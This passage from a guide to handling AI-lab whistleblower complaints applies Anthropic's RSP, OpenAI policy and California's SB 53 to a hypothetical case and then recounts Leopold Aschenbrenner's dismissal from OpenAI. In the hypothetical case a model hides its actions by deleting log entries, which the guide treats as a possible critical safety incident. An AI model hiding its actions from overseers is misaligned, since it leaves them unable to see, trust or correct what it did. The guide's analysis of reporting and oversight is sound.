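| Tests cut to six days | AI Safety Concern, or misconduct if someone intentionally broke a policy | Covered if the cut breached the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) | Protected if she reasonably believes it broke the company's published framework, or created a danger of catastrophe and she is a covered employee | Probably protected if she explains whom the untested model could endanger |
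| Model hid actions | AI Safety Concern | Covered only if it involved a breach of the RSP | Possibly a critical safety incident, and her report is protected on the same terms as above | Depends on what the model hid and whom it could endanger |
| Moved for objecting | Retaliation, which is misconduct | Covered if she had objected to a breach of the RSP | She may have a claim if her objection was protected | She may have a claim if her objection was a protected disclosure |
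| Manager was rude | Excluded, unless it was bullying or broke another policy | Not covered | Not covered | A grievance, on these facts |

The handler should start with the hidden actions, because the logs may disappear and a legal deadline may already apply. If the company discovered a critical safety incident on 3 March, California's 15-day reporting period ends on 18 March. As in the earlier programming test example, the main doubt is whether the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Someone should copy the logs the same day, and the legal team should decide whether to report without waiting to find out why the researcher changed teams.

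The claim about shorter tests is also urgent, since the release is only a week away. The handler should ask which tests the team dropped, because the number of days is weak evidence on its own. If new software completes the same tests in six days, the claim is weak. If the team skipped every test of whether the model can help with biological weapons, the claim is strong, and a reviewer should answer it before the release. Even OpenAI's 30-day update for misconduct would not be due until 8 April, so the model could be on sale before the researcher heard anything. At Anthropic, if the cut broke no commitment in the RSP, no published rule would require a reply before the release either.

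An employment investigator should examine the move to another team. The transfer came only two days after the objection, but the investigator should check whether the company had already planned it and whether it moved anyone else. OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes reducing someone's responsibilities and excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so her manager might argue that her work was poor. OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after such an investigation closes to ask about further retaliation, which is useful because a manager may wait until the investigation is over to retaliate.

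If she sued under SB 53 as a covered employee, the burden of proof could help her. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains that once an employee has shown a violation on the balance of the evidence, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions. She would still have to show that her email of 4 March was a protected disclosure. This is a weak point in her case, because she objected to the tests but did not mention the deleted log entries, and "six days is too short" does not describe a particular danger.

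The rudeness may need only a conversation, but the handler should ask what the manager said. If he called her work sloppy, the complaint is a matter for human resources. If he told her to stop writing things down about the model, his words are evidence for the other three claims.

One claim can be false without making the others false. The investigator might find that the company had decided on the transfer in February, but the model would still have deleted the log entries. The manager could still have punished her for objecting even if the reviewer finds that the shorter tests were adequate. If she exaggerated one claim, that is a reason to be more careful with any other claim that depends only on her word, but the test schedule and the logs can be checked without relying on it.

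She might want to remain anonymous. Several people could have noticed the shorter tests and the missing log entries, so she could report those through the anonymous hotline and leave out the transfer. However, her manager already knows that she objected and may guess that she wrote the report. Anonymity would also make retaliation harder to prove, because the company could say it did not know who wrote the report.

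### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI

A real dispute is usually harder to sort, because the two sides disagree about what happened. In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on a team dedicated to keeping AI safe for society. Woo and Palazzolo, citing a person with knowledge of the situation, reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The reporters could not establish what the two had allegedly leaked.

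In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The human resources department then gave him a formal warning, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary on the interview, adds that by his account the department called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. He also said the company questioned him about his team's loyalty before firing him.

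The alleged leak involved a different document. Aschenbrenner said it contained his ideas about the safety and security measures that more advanced AI would require, and that he had sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI alleged that it contained sensitive information, which he denied. He acknowledged that the company gave the leak as a reason for firing him, but NDTV quotes him as saying that OpenAI had also made "very explicit" that the security memo was a major reason.

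Different people could have handled most of the questions in this dispute. Security specialists could have tested the memo's claims without judging his conduct. Someone outside the dispute could have compared the shared document with what OpenAI had already made public. The warning was an employment matter, but if it was punishment for going to the board, the board needed to know, because other employees would then be less likely to report security problems to the board.

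If Aschenbrenner's account is right, human resources judged a security memo it was not qualified to judge, much as in McDow's case. If OpenAI's is right, he had a genuine concern and also broke a confidentiality rule, so the company could discipline him for the leak but still had to answer the memo. Both accounts could also be partly true. The public evidence, mainly his interview and press reports, is not enough to determine how much the memo contributed to his dismissal. SB 53 did not exist at the time. If it had, and if he had been a covered employee and had shown that the memo was a protected disclosure that contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have had to prove it had an independent reason to fire him.
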